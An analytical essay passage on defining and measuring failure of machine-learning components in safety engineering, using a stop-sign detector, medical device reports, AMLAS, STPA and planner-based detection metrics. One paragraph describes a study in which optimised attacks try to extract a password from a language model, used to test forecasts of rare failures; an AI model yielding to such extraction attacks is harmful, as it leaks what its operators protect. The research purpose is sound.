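People who hold that every wrong output is a failure can answer part of this objection by allowing a tolerance. Let *L* measure the distance between the model's output *f*(*x*) and the reference answer *g*(*x*). The output is then wrong only if *L*(*f*(*x*), *g*(*x*)) exceeds some threshold *t*, so a liver outline that is off by a few pixels no longer counts as wrong.

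Engineers commonly measure agreement between boxes by intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. They often accept a box that scores at least 0.5. If a stop sign fills a square of 40 by 40 pixels, a box of the right size that sits 4 pixels too far to the left scores 0.82, and one that sits 14 pixels too far to the left scores 0.48 and fails.

The figure of 0.5 is a convention for comparing detectors and has nothing to do with braking. A box 36 pixels tall around the same sign scores 0.9 and passes. But if the braking program estimates distance from the height of the box, it will place a sign 50 metres away at about 56 metres. Whether that error matters depends on how much margin the program leaves. So the team can't choose a tolerance by looking at the detector alone, and when it chooses one, it is writing part of the missing specification.

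A tolerance doesn't account for severity. Delseny and colleagues point out that training loss functions, which score how wrong each output is, usually ignore the effect of an error on safety. In their example, overlooking a pedestrian is catastrophic, while detecting one who isn't there is less serious because it only makes the car brake abruptly. A single row has room for one severity score, and the team would probably enter the score for the missed pedestrian.

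Treating every wrong output as the same failure can push the design in the wrong direction. Suppose the stop-sign detector misses 10 signs in a test and reports 10 that do not exist. The developers lower the confidence threshold for reporting a sign, and it now misses 2 and reports 30 that do not exist. Wrong outputs have risen from 20 to 32, so if they all share one row in the failure table, that row's occurrence score can only stay the same or rise. Yet missed signs, the error that sends cars into junctions, are now five times rarer. Whether the change is worth making depends on how dangerous the extra braking is, and the team cannot weigh that with a single row.

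Separate rows for missed signs and invented signs make the trade-off between them visible. This split is consistent with the single-failure-mode argument, since both are incorrect outputs, but the team must then decide how finely to divide them. However many of these rows the team adds, none will record an output that matches the reference answer and still contributes to an accident.

### Reporting malfunctions one at a time

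Medical device regulators already collect reports of failures case by case. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) defines a malfunction as the "failure of a device to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended". The specifications include every claim on the label, and "otherwise perform as intended" covers devices whose specifications are incomplete. A neighbouring rule on the surveillance of devices after sale, in the online edition of the code (eCFR), is stricter and counts any deviation from a device's performance specifications or intended use as a device failure.

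Under the Code of Federal Regulations, medical device manufacturers must report a malfunction to the Food and Drug Administration if a repeat of it would probably cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. A frozen model repeats its error when it gets the same input again, but that hardly ever happens, because no two patients produce identical scans. To decide whether one wrong output must be reported, somebody therefore has to judge what class of cases it belongs to, such as small tumours near the edge of the lung, and how often such cases arise.

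Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, studied how this works in practice by matching 823 FDA-cleared devices with AI functions to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. About 91% of the reports were coded as malfunctions, compared with 77% for devices without AI. The reports were concentrated in a few products. Two of them, a system that identifies microbes from patients' samples and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app, accounted for 594 reports. The paper attributes more than 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, but in its breakdown by device type, the four most-reported types account for only 82%.

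Most of the reports on these two products concerned plainly wrong outputs, either a misidentified microbe or a false glucose reading. Individual reports work well for such errors because a second test can supply the reference answer. Even so, the cause given in these reports was often wrong. One user of the glucose monitor had put in an expired strip. After a heart scan wrongly came back clear, the manufacturer found that an analyst, not the software, had made the mistake. Both deaths in the sample were apparently unrelated to the device.

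Many reports also lacked the details that would let an engineer sort the errors. None gave the event's location, 32% had no date, and 73% did not state whether the person reporting was a health professional. The official categories are also coarse. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorted FDA reports under an international scheme with 27 top-level kinds of device problem, one of which covers software, including both conventional programs and AI systems.

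The reports cannot give an occurrence score, because nobody records how often each device is used. A product may have few reports because it makes few errors, or because physicians found it useless and stopped looking at it. Babic and colleagues note that people do not normally report the latter.

Some errors exist only across many cases. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease that the patient turns out not to have. That result alone does not show a malfunction, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If the device gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 are ill, something is wrong with it, but no report on a single patient would reveal it. Likewise, when the stop-sign detector gives a red advertising board a score of 0.8, an engineer can call the box wrong, but can judge the score only by checking how many of the other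 things that scored 0.8 were stop signs.

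## The view that failure is falling short of a written requirement

Some errors show up only across many cases, so some engineers write down how well the model must perform overall and count anything worse as a failure. Such a requirement might let the stop-sign detector miss at most one sign in 500. The detector would then fail if it missed one in 400, but not if it missed one in 1,000.

Engineers treat the pump the same way. They check whether it moves 80 litres a minute, not what happens to each litre. The view also fits the IEC's definition, under which an item fails when it can no longer perform a *required* function. But it relies on whoever writes the requirement to get it right, and they might not. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025), a survey from the University of York, links missing or misunderstood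 requirements to accidents. One of its main examples is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018.

### Requirements that cover part of the job

Salay and colleagues' rule that pedestrians are under 9 feet tall is a partial specification, because it describes only one property of a pedestrian. They suggested that such rules could filter out false detections, guide training, or serve as tests of the finished model.

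A team could write similar rules for stop signs. If no stop sign on the road is wider than 1.2 metres, a box that implies a sign 3 metres wide is wrong whatever it contains. Signs also stay put, so if the detector places one 60 metres ahead and the car drives 20 metres towards it, the detector should then place it 40 metres ahead. But the width rule catches only signs that don't exist, and missing a real sign is more dangerous. The position rule catches a sign that the detector loses halfway through an approach, but not one it never found. Rules can also have exceptions. For example, a filter that discards any detected person taller than 9 feet would turn a correct detection of a stilt walker into a miss.

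Shahbeigi and Hawkins consider partial specification workable, but they find it hard to define how much specification is enough. They expect engineers to cover the gaps by monitoring the model in operation.

A team can also require the detector's output to be stable, which takes even less knowledge of stop signs. The detector should give the same answer when a frame is brightened slightly or a little noise is added. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) defines this property, robustness, for a small region around an input. Robustness for a given label is the probability that the model predicts that label for an input from the region, with inputs weighted by how often they occur in use. A stricter version requires the same label everywhere in the region, so a single counterexample violates it.

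A stable answer can still be wrong. Dong and colleagues point out that a classifier that outputs "dog" for every image is perfectly robust, and by the same reasoning a detector that never reported a stop sign would pass any stability test. They therefore count only robustness towards the true label, which they call astuteness, as evidence of reliability. This again requires a reference answer, although one label now applies to a whole region instead of a single image.

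Somebody must also choose the size of the region. If it is too large, it may contain both a stop sign and a red advertising board. Earlier research that Dong and colleagues cite found a comfortable margin in common image data sets, where half the smallest distance between two images with different labels was three to seven times the radius that researchers usually test. But these tests cover only small disturbances, and fog changes almost every pixel in a frame by a large amount. Shahbeigi and Hawkins found no agreed formal definition of robustness. In computer vision the term usually means resistance to noise, partly hidden objects or deliberate attacks, and in language processing it may mean resistance to typing errors and slang.

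Human performance can set the limit for larger changes. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022), a paper from a software engineering conference, gives the rule in its title. Shahbeigi and Hawkins describe earlier work in which Hu and colleagues applied the rule to geometric changes in images for automated driving, requiring the learned component to detect any object that a human driver can still detect after the change. If a branch covers a third of a stop sign, a detector that misses the sign has failed only if drivers still recognise it.

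The rule turns a vague question about pixels into one that an experiment can answer. The team still has to run the experiment, and because people don't always agree on what an image shows, it must decide which drivers to test and how many of them must succeed. The rule is also lenient in thick fog, where a driver might miss the sign but a car with a map of junctions could still stop.

Regulators compare whole systems in a similar way. According to Dong and colleagues, French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, and makers of new medical devices in the United States must show that their devices are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. For self-driving cars, researchers have studied targets ranging from as safe as human drivers to a hundred times safer. Dong and colleagues added that no commonly accepted practice existed for systems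 with learned components.

### From hazards to requirements

None of these rules connects the detector to the accident it might cause. A method from the University of York, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), is meant to make that connection. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe six stages:

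1. Engineers define what the component does, in what system and under what conditions, and which of the system's safety requirements apply to it. At this stage they don't mention machine learning, so the requirements would apply equally to any other technology.
2. They translate these into requirements for the model, covering at least its performance and its robustness.
3. They set requirements for the data and collect it.
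4. They train candidate models and select one.
5. They verify the selected model on data that they didn't use in training.
6. They check that it still meets the system's requirements once it is part of the vehicle.

At each stage, the engineers also fill in a template for part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The method covers models trained on labelled examples before they enter service and is not mainly intended for generative AI.

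Under AMLAS, if verification reveals conditions in which the model breaks a requirement, the team analyses them and may then modify the robustness requirements and collect more data. This is reasonable when the first draft overlooked something, such as signs covered in snow, but it would also let a team relax a requirement until its model passed. The second stage guards against this by requiring experts to review the model's requirements against those of the system, or engineers to simulate a system that obeys them and observe what happens.

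Shahbeigi and Hawkins examined this translation and found that AMLAS states what a team must demonstrate but gives little detail on how to write a good requirement, assess it, or trace it back to the system. Hawkins helped develop AMLAS, so this is partly self-criticism. In their survey, they found few concrete solutions elsewhere. They propose a "satisfaction argument", a written explanation of why meeting the lower-level requirement is enough to meet the higher-level one.

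Familiar performance measures don't supply that explanation. Recall is the share of real signs that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its reported signs that are real. Recall alone doesn't determine whether a detector is safe, because the danger of a missed sign depends on the circumstances. Shahbeigi and Hawkins give the example of a missed speed-limit sign, which poses less risk on an empty highway than on a busy one.

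### The BSI stop-sign case

Hawkins (2025) works through this translation for a road-sign detector in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, using the same stop-sign example as the AMLAS paper. BSI, the British standards body, published the document in January 2025 to show how a team could apply the new standard.

Engineers start with the whole vehicle, using the methods of ISO 26262 to decide how many missed stop signs are acceptable per 1,000 miles. Hawkins gives no number, but Paterson and colleagues suggest deriving one from the performance of a careful and competent human driver. Engineers then divide this limit by the number of stop signs the car is likely to pass in 1,000 miles to get the permitted probability of missing any one sign. To use invented figures, if the limit were one miss and the car passed 500 signs, the probability would be 0.2%.

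The car has several chances to find each sign, because the camera records it in many frames. The engineers therefore consider the frame rate, how many detections the decision program needs before it acts, and how far away the car must begin to brake. Hawkins arrives at three requirements:

- The detector must correctly detect stop signs on the car's planned path in 95% of the frames in which a stop sign is within 80 metres.
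- Where no stop sign exists, it "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The second requirement exists because a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind, or may provoke other drivers into sudden overtaking. The 99% in its wording could mean two things. If it is how often the detector must report no false sign, false signs are allowed in fewer than 1% of frames. If it is the limit on false detections, a detector that reported a sign that wasn't there in nine frames out of ten would pass. Hawkins can't have meant the second, and in the AMLAS paper, Paterson and colleagues put the limit for false detections at "less than 1% in each frame". Still, a supplier and a carmaker could both sign the BSI wording and disagree about whether the detector had failed.

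The position requirement deals with signs that apply to other traffic. If a sign is meant for vehicles leaving a motorway and the detector places it on the main carriageway, the car may brake abruptly among fast traffic.

Hawkins next translates the three requirements into one score, mean average precision (mAP), and requires at least 0.90. Average precision is the detector's precision averaged over the levels of recall it reaches as an engineer lowers the confidence threshold for reporting a sign. A box counts as correct only if it overlaps the labelled box enough, so the score also reflects position. One score makes it easier to choose between models, but a model can make up for missed signs with fewer false detections. Hawkins acknowledges this trade-off and asks the team to justify the 0.90 limit.

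As part of that justification, both documents ask the team to show that a box with too little overlap to pass also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. That would prove only that the overlap test is not too strict. For safety, the team needs to prove the converse, that any box that breaks the 1.2-metre limit also fails the overlap test, and this may be false. For instance, the 36-pixel box that scored 0.9 for overlap put its sign about 6 metres too far away when the car judged distance from the height of the box. A system that combines several sensors could do better, but a test of the boxes alone would not prove it.

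The detector must also keep its score of 0.90 across the conditions Hawkins lists: four levels of rain, four of fog, four of glare, three of general light, three of how much of the sign is hidden and three of damage. That makes 1,728 combinations, and the team must find images of every viable one. The example uses about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign, collected on German roads. Even if most combinations are not viable, the images would be spread thinly. The set contained too few frames with heavy rain, so the developers in the example made more images, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain. The detector's performance in glare would then depend partly on how closely artificial glare resembles real glare.

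For the final tests, Hawkins again wants the detector to be no worse than a competent human driver at spotting stop signs in fog. But the tests he describes measure how much artificial haze the team can add before the detector's score falls below 0.90. The chosen model stays at or above that score up to a haze level of 0.5. To use that result, the team must still show that 0.5 covers the thickest fog in the table and that human drivers do no better there. If the model meets its requirements in only part of the range, the team must report this under ISO/PAS 8800 to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle.

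### Frames and encounters

The case begins with missed signs per 1,000 miles and ends with missed frames, and the change of unit matters. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres a second, about 45 miles an hour, and its camera records 10 frames a second. The car covers the last 80 metres before a sign in 4 seconds, so the sign is in range for 40 frames.

Three detectors can be compared over 1,000 signs, or 40,000 frames. The first misses 5% of frames at random, the second misses one sign in 20 throughout, and the third misses one sign in 10 for the first 20 frames and then detects it.

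| Detector | Frames missed | Signs never detected | Signs first detected at about 40 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses frames at random | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Misses one sign in 20 throughout | 2,000 | 50 | 0 |
| Misses one sign in 10 until half-way | 2,000 | 0 | 100 |

All three detectors detect the sign in 95% of frames. The first would practically never miss a whole sign, since the chance of 40 independent misses in a row is about 1 in 10^52. Only the car with the second detector drives past signs. The car with the third always stops, but for one sign in 10 it has to brake harshly, at about 5 metres per second squared. A car that began braking at 67 metres would need only 3 metres per second squared.

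Real detectors are likely to resemble the second and third more than the first, because successive frames show almost the same scene. Whatever hides a sign in one frame, such as glare or a branch, usually hides it in the next. Misses are therefore unlikely to be scattered randomly, which would be easier to handle.

Paterson and colleagues word the requirement slightly differently, asking the detector to find "any stop sign" in 95% of frames. If this means 95% for each sign, both detectors fail. The first fails because, even with random misses, about a third of signs are missed in three or more of their 40 frames, and so are detected in less than 95% of them. A harmless detector therefore fails the requirement if it applies to each sign, while a dangerous one passes if it applies to all frames pooled together.

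Pooling frames also gives more weight to slow approaches. A car that approaches a sign at 5 metres a second records 160 frames instead of 40, so its approach counts four times as much, even though slow approaches are the least dangerous.

False detections raise the same problem. At 10 frames a second, a limit of 1% allows a false detection in about one frame every 10 seconds. If they occur in isolated frames, the decision program can ignore them by waiting for several detections in a row. If they all come from one red advertising board that the detector mistakes for a stop sign in every frame, the car brakes.

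Hawkins mentions that a better requirement would have to be based on how many times the car must detect each sign to respond safely. A team could use that number to write, for example, that the detector must find at least 99.8% of signs in at least three frames before the car comes within 67 metres. Such a requirement is based on encounters with signs, as the hazard analysis was at the start. It also depends on the braking program, so the people who write the requirement can't treat the detector as a separate product.

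### The evidence a rate needs

Once a team has a required miss rate, it must show that the detector meets it. If the detector misses each sign with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of no misses in *n* signs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is about −3. So a team that tests *n* signs and sees no misses can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most about 3/*n*.

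To support the limit of 0.2%, the detector has to find 1,500 signs in a row. If it misses one, the team has to test it on about 2,370 signs in total, with no further misses. At 500 signs per 1,000 miles, testing on 1,500 signs takes 3,000 miles of driving, which is feasible. A limit a hundred times stricter would take 300,000 miles with no misses.

These figures hold only if the trials are independent. The 1,500 signs produce 60,000 frames, and a team that treated every frame as a separate trial would claim a bound 40 times tighter than its evidence supports. Driving past the same 15 signs a hundred times doesn't give 1,500 independent trials either, at least if the team wants to learn about signs elsewhere. Dong and colleagues also assume that successive inputs are independent, which is clearly false for frames from a video camera.

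The evidence also applies to only one version of the model. Salay and colleagues noted that training can produce a different model even on the same data, which makes it hard to reuse earlier safety assessments. If a team retrains the detector after a miss, it has to start counting again. Salay and colleagues also thought better training data alone was unlikely to bring the error rate low enough for the most critical functions. They recommended adding protection in the surrounding software, such as a second recogniser with a different model and training set, so that a disagreement between the two serves as a warning.

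A test set must also match the proportions of conditions on the road, and test sets often don't. The development data in Hawkins's case contain equal numbers of each type of sign, and the verification data contain extra images of fog, darkness and hidden signs. Both choices help find weaknesses, but a score on such data is not the rate drivers would experience.

Dong and colleagues offer a way to correct for this. They divide the space of possible inputs into many small cells. For each cell *i* they estimate how often inputs from it occur in use, O*ᵢ*, and how often the model is wrong inside it, λ*ᵢ*. The probability that the model gets the next input wrong is then the weighted sum

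λ = O₁λ₁ + O₂λ₂ + … + O*ₘ*λ*ₘ*

over all *m* cells. The low-sun example worked the same way with only two cells, approaches into low sun and all others.

The method was tested on points in a square, each with one of two labels. The square was divided into 62,500 cells, and the model's average error over the cells was 0.30%. Weighting each cell by how often inputs fall in it raised the average to 0.49%, so the model was worse where inputs were common. Its error on held-out test data was 1.8%, well above either figure.

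Part of that gap may come from how the method assigns true labels. Most cells contain no labelled example, so Dong and colleagues take the true label of an empty cell to be the one the model predicts most often there. If the model gives the same wrong label throughout a cell, the method counts every prediction there as correct. They state this assumption along with others, such as that the collected data represent real use.

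The published upper bound is also doubtful. The paper gives 0.4899%, barely above the estimate. This matches the paper's formula only if the column labeled as variance contains standard deviations. If it contains variances, the bound should be about 0.9%.

For photographs, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so nobody could test them all. Dong and colleagues therefore compress the images into a smaller set of features, use these to estimate how often each kind of image occurs, and test a random sample of cells. Each cell took about 7 seconds on a standard set of small colour photographs. Weighting errors by use is sound, but for a road camera both the weights and the labels would be rough estimates.

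### Failure modes missing from the test set

A fleet of cars passes far more signs than any test includes, so its worst failures may never appear in testing. In 2025, Jones and co-authors proposed a way to forecast them. They score every test input by how close the model comes to failing. For a chatbot, the score might be based on the probability of a harmful reply, which is informative even when no harmful reply occurs. They take the 10 highest scores among *M* inputs and estimate that a share *i*/(*M* + 1) of all inputs would exceed the *i*-th highest. When the scores are plotted against these shares on a logarithmic scale, they often lie close to a straight line, which the researchers extend to forecast the highest score among, say, a billion inputs.

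*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses the errors in this forecast. Random noise usually makes the forecast too high, which Schwarzer and Niekum described as the direction that favours safety in an abstract under the paper's earlier title, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*. But the forecast can be far too low if deployment contains a rare, high-risk kind of input that the test set lacks, because the line describes only the other inputs.

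Schwarzer and Niekum demonstrated this with a language model instructed never to reveal a password. Most of the prompts were moderately clever attempts to extract it, but 0.32% were much stronger attacks that an algorithm had optimised against the model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of the strong attacks, while a simulated deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one, so the forecast was too low, as they had intended.

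They also used real prompts that other researchers had marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models they tried. This shows the problem occurs outside artificial experiments, but it doesn't prove that a missing kind of prompt was the cause. The forecast would also be too low if the highest scores rose faster than a straight line.

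The remedy is to retrain the model until its worst failures follow the line. In the password game, this reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a version that changed the model as little as possible reduced it by a factor of 3.2. However, the training data contained the rare attacks, and Schwarzer and Niekum tested the models only on the kinds of task used in training. The method helps with a rare failure mode that a team already has examples of, but there is no evidence yet that it helps with one that nobody has thought of.

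The 3/*n* bound avoids this weakness because it involves no extrapolation. If a detector finds all of 1,500 signs that the team picked at random from the road, then with 95% confidence any kind of sign it always misses makes up at most about 0.2% of signs. But for a fleet that passes 10 million signs, the bound still allows 20,000 misses, which could all have the same cause.

### Single outputs or rates

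Single wrong outputs suit a worksheet in some ways. A missed sign has a time, a place and a photograph, so an engineer can look for the triggering condition, and the team can count such events for the occurrence score. But the count doesn't reflect how much error the car can tolerate. The detector that misses frames at random would have 2,000 failures counted against it over 1,000 signs, even though the car would stop at every sign. The count also leaves out errors that exist only across many cases, such as misleading confidence scores.

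A rate takes both into account if the team chooses the right unit, but it is harder to enter on a worksheet. If the weights are frozen and the mix of conditions is fixed, whether the detector meets its limit doesn't change, so an occurrence score would mostly reflect how much the team trusts its test. The detection score changes too, because nobody in a car could notice that the miss rate had risen from 0.2% to 0.4%. Only someone who collected records from many cars would find out.

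Counting whole encounters with signs avoids some of these problems, because people can investigate each encounter, and the rate of missed encounters relates directly to the hazard. But the rate doesn't show where the misses happen. If the limit is one miss per 1,000 miles, a fleet that drives 10 million miles a year may miss 10,000 signs, and all of them could be at one junction that faces the rising sun. About 27 cars would then drive through that junction without stopping every morning, and the detector would still meet its requirement. The team could set a separate limit for low sun, but only if it anticipated that condition.

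## The view that only outputs contributing to a hazard matter

A detector can meet its required rate even though 27 cars drive through the same junction without stopping every morning. Some engineers therefore start from the accident and ask which of the model's outputs could contribute to it. They care far more about a correct output that can lead to harm than about a wrong output that cannot.

### Hazard contribution modes

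Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, built a classification on this idea. A hazard contribution mode is a way in which the output of a learned component can bring the whole system into a hazardous state. Smith and colleagues ask whether the output is expected, meaning that it resembles what the developers saw when they validated the model, and whether it is accurate or in error compared with a reference value. This gives four modes, each with an example from their paper:

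- **Expected and accurate.** A car measures its distance to a lane marking correctly, but road workers have removed that marking and traces of it remain.
- **Expected with error.** Small sensor errors add up, the model places the lane boundaries farther away than they are, and the car drifts out of its lane.
- **Unexpected and accurate.** A drone takes the avoiding action that its training rewarded, and the action breaks the rules of the air.
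- **Unexpected with error.** A model that did well on average in validation misses a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background.

Expected and unexpected outputs can be equally dangerous, but they call for different remedies. Developers can prevent many expected outputs with better data, training and tests. For unexpected outputs, they have to rely more on monitors and backup systems that act while the car is driving.

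The boundary between the expected and unexpected categories is unclear. Abhishek Gupta, who summarised the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, pointed out in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components (Research Summary)* (2020) that the scheme needs a sharper definition of normal operating conditions. When the stop-sign detector misses a sign against low sun, the miss is unexpected if the validation set had no such frames and expected if it had many. The category therefore depends on the validation set as well as the model.

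### Accurate, acceptable, failed and unsafe

Smith and colleagues use a diagram to show why "wrong" and "dangerous" are separate judgments. The correct value runs through the middle, and outputs lie at various distances from it. Three limits apply to them:

- Outputs within the accuracy bounds are accurate.
- Outputs outside those bounds that still meet the requirement are inaccurate but operationally acceptable. Outputs that break the requirement have failed.
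- Outputs beyond the safety threshold are unsafe. Engineers derive this threshold from the whole system, so it can cut across the other two limits.

For example, suppose the stop-sign detector counts as accurate if it places a sign within 0.5 metres of its true position, and the requirement is 1.2 metres, as in Hawkins's case. Suppose also that on one short, wet approach the car can stop in time only if the detector places the sign no more than 0.3 metres too far away. I invented the 0.5 and 0.3 metre figures.

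| Where the detector places the sign | Accurate | Meets the requirement | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m too far | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.4 m too far | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.8 m too near | No | Yes | Yes |
| 0.8 m too far | No | Yes | No |
| 2 m too far | No | No | No |
| 2 m too near | No | No | Yes |

A team that checked only the requirement would accept the first four outputs, two of which are unsafe, and reject the last, which is safe.

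The requirement is arguably badly written, and changing it to "at most 0.3 metres too far" would make every unsafe output in the table also a failure. But the team would know to make that change only after working out what the car needs in order to stop.

### Two accurate outputs that cause harm

The lane-marking example is harder to fix by tightening a limit. The model detects a line and estimates the distance to it correctly to the centimetre, but the line is an old marking, and the car follows it into the neighbouring lane. Smith and colleagues trace this to training data that left out temporary and removed markings. They class the output as expected, which is odd because the developers had never tested the model on such roads.

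The output is accurate if the labellers marked every visible line, but wrong if they marked only the lines that drivers should follow. In the second case, an ordinary test would catch the error, provided that the test set included such a road. The stop-sign detector has a similar problem when a council replaces a junction with a roundabout and leaves the old sign standing. It correctly detects the sign, but the car may brake hard in moving traffic.

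In the drone example, the drone learned to avoid collisions by reinforcement learning, without labels, so "accurate" means that it chose the action with the highest reward. Banking left was a good choice in some of the situations it trained on. But when two aircraft meet head-on, the rules of the air require each to bank right, which moves them apart. If the drone banks left while the other pilot banks right, both aircraft move to the same side.

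Avižienis and colleagues would probably place the fault in the specification, because the reward did not include the rule. But a team that compared the drone's actions only with the reward would find no error. The single failure mode that Salay and colleagues proposed, an incorrect output for some input, would not help that team. To find the error, somebody has to compare the actions with the rules of the air, which come from outside the model.

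### System-theoretic process analysis

Smith and colleagues begin with a component's output and work upwards. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and her colleagues at MIT developed, analysts instead begin with the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They draw the system as a set of controllers that issue commands and receive feedback, and ask when each command would be unsafe. They then look for scenarios that would lead a controller to issue an unsafe command or withhold a necessary one.

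A command can be unsafe in four ways. A car might not brake for a stop sign that applies to its road, or it might brake unnecessarily when another car is close behind. It might also brake too late, or release the brakes before it has stopped. All four can be described without referring to a neural network or assuming that any component has failed.

The detector that misses 5% of frames at random shows why this is useful. It seemed harmless earlier because it almost never misses a whole sign. Suppose the braking program acts only after seven detections in a row, so that false detections in a few frames cannot stop the car. At 20 metres a second and 10 frames a second, the car goes from 80 metres to 68 metres from the sign over seven frames, which leaves just enough room to brake gently. The chance of detecting the sign in all seven frames is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. On the other 30% of approaches,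 the count starts again and the car brakes later and harder than planned. The detector meets its requirement and the braking program does what its author intended, so a worksheet with one row for each component's failures could miss the problem.

Hazards are also easier to write down than correct outputs. "The car enters a junction without stopping" is a short sentence that a regulator, a driver and an engineer can all understand. But STPA gives no probabilities, so a team that needs an occurrence score has to get it elsewhere. It also covers only the contexts that the analysts think of, so a team that never imagined an abandoned stop sign would not ask whether braking for it was unsafe.

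### Scoring errors by their effect on driving

Standard scores for object detectors count missing a distant parked car the same as missing a car braking directly ahead. If only errors that contribute to a hazard matter, a carmaker relying on these scores could choose the wrong detector. Since 2020 several groups have tested this, mostly on nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long.

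Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, used a driving planner to weigh the errors. They trained a neural network on about 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths. From a map and the positions of nearby objects, the network estimates where the car will be over the next four seconds, as a probability for each 30-centimetre square. They ran it twice on each scene, once with the objects that people had labelled and once with the objects that the detector had found. If *P* and *Q* are the two sets of probabilities for a given moment, the difference between them is

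D(*P*, *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)),

summed over all squares *x*. Adding this up over the four seconds gives the planning KL-divergence (PKL). It is zero if the detector's errors leave the plan unchanged.

Philion and colleagues then took 75 scenes on which PKL disagreed with the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines mean average precision (mAP) with errors in position, size, heading and speed. They asked paid online workers which of two sets of errors in the same scene was more dangerous, and the workers sided with PKL in 79% of 730 responses. Some comments suggested that workers had mistaken a phantom object for a real collision, and the study shows only that PKL matches untrained people's intuitions. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) points out that PKL also assumes an error is more harmful the more it changes the plan. A car that stops for a phantom object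 on an empty road changes its plan a great deal without much danger.

The choice of score matters most among good detectors, which are the ones a carmaker chooses from. Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020), in *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, computed PKL for every entry in the nuScenes detection challenge. The rank correlation between PKL and mAP, where 1 means the same order, was 0.93 over all entries but only 0.47 among entries with an mAP above 0.45. Some of that drop is expected, because correlations tend to weaken when the range narrows.

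Guo and colleagues' results for night driving show how such scores can mislead. At night, one leading detector found objects much less well, and its mAP fell from 0.65 to 0.39. Yet its PKL, for which lower is better, improved from 0.65 to 0.25. They suggest that planning is easier at night because roads have fewer objects, especially pedestrians. Missing a stop sign at an empty junction would also leave most plans for avoiding traffic unchanged, but the car would be safe only by luck. Smith and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a hazard as a state with the potential for harm, whether or not harm follows.

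Ceccarelli and Montecchi used a simpler method that needs no planner. In *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022), they gave each object a weight between 0 and 1 based on its current distance, how close it will pass if nothing changes its speed or direction, and how soon. Each of the three parts is 1 − (*x*/*Z*)², or zero if *x* exceeds a chosen limit *Z*, and they combine as

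κ = 1 − (1 − κ_d)(1 − κ_r)(1 − κ_t).

Suppose the limits are 30 metres for current distance, 20 metres for closest distance and 8 seconds for the time until the car is closest. A car 15 metres away that will pass within 10 metres in 4 seconds scores 0.75 on each part and 0.98 overall. A car 40 metres away and receding scores zero, so missing it carries no penalty.

Ceccarelli and Montecchi ranked nine detectors by average precision for cars, first in the ordinary way and then with these weights, under 1,500 combinations of limits. The ranking changed in 567 combinations when a detection had to lie within 0.5 metres of the true position to count, and in 1,425 when 4 metres was enough. The score differences behind these changes were often tiny. In one comparison, the detector with the best ordinary score led another by 0.837 to 0.835 but trailed it by 0.877 to 0.881 with the weights. They did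 not claim that any of the nine was safe.

A different ranking isn't necessarily a better one, so researchers have to compare the scores with how the car drives, which so far they have done in simulation. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, put 16 detectors into the same simulated car and drove each over 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, report a similar comparison from their own earlier work. They had devised a score called NDS-USC, which is higher if the predicted box covers the whole object as seen from the car and is no farther away than the object. The table shows how closely each score tracked collisions, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation.

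| Score | Schreier and colleagues | Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.903 | 0.699 |
| NDS | 0.907 | 0.806 |
| Average precision weighted towards near objects | 0.955 | not tested |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.770 | not tested |
| NDS-USC | not tested | 0.925 |

The result for changes in the planned path is evidence against planner-based scores, although Schreier and colleagues did not test PKL itself and used only one planner. Weighting errors by distance predicted collisions best, but it predicted overall driving quality worse than the unweighted score did, because it favours cautious cars that complete less of their route. With 16 detectors, small differences between correlations could be due to chance. The evidence supports weighting errors by danger, but a more elaborate model of danger may not work better than distance alone.

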